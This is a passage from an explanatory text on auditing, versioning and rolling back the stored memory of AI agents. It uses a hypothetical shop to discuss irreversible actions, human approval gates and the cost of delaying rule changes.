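Commercial systems offer simpler histories. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, every change to a memory in Claude Managed Agents adds a version that records the kind of change and who made it, such as a user or an agent's session. The versions remain after someone deletes the memory, but Anthropic guarantees to keep them only for a limited period. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can return to an earlier version. They can also remove sensitive text from the history while keeping the record of who changed the memory and when. Removing the text protects a customer's privacy, but it also prevents an auditor from seeing what the agent had read.

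This history covers only the memory. Restoring last month's memory does not restore last month's agent if the prompt, the model or the tools have changed since. The shop also has to store the step grade and the grader's version separately, because the version record has no fields for them.

Research has paid much less attention to these tasks than to finding and using memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state. Retrieval featured in 269 of them, auditing in 88 and rollback in 27. The collection is incomplete, but the gap is large. According to Ding and colleagues, auditing and rollback tend to fail together because both need a record of which entries led to which action, and nobody can reliably reconstruct that record later if the agent didn't save it at the time.

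### What rollback cannot undo, and what gates cost

Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring an agent's stored information, repairing a half-finished task, and reversing an effect outside the system. Reversing an outside effect is the hardest of the three and appears least often in the literature. When the shop removes the photograph rule, the agent stops issuing refunds without photographs, but customers keep the money it has already paid. The shop can ask for some of it back or write to those affected, but these are new actions with their own drawbacks. If a message revealed another customer's address, the shop cannot make that address private again.

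The operator therefore has to identify irreversible actions before a trial starts. For these actions, Lonkar suggests requiring human approval or using a shadow mode, in which the new version proposes actions without carrying them out.

Stored information can be hard to restore too. An agent may have copied a bad entry into a summary or used it to write a rule, and deleting the original entry doesn't change the summary or the rule.

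Gates also delay good changes. Suppose the photograph rule saves 5 units per case and the shop has 100 suitable cases a day. Limiting the rule to 5% of them for two weeks gives up

5 × 0.95 × 100 × 14 = 6,650 units

If the rule instead did 20 units of harm per case, the same limit would prevent a loss of 26,600 units. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the rule is harmful is above 5 / (5 + 20) = 20%. A rule about greetings could do much less harm, so its trial could be shorter.

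The delay is harder to manage for memory because memory grows so quickly. JitRL stores every action, so a shop with 1,000 conversations a day and eight actions in each would add 8,000 entries daily. The shop could not replay old cases to test each entry, but it could collect the day's entries in a separate copy of the memory, test them together overnight and release them in the morning. The agent would then learn a day late, and if a batch failed, the shop would have to split it and test the parts to find the entries responsible.
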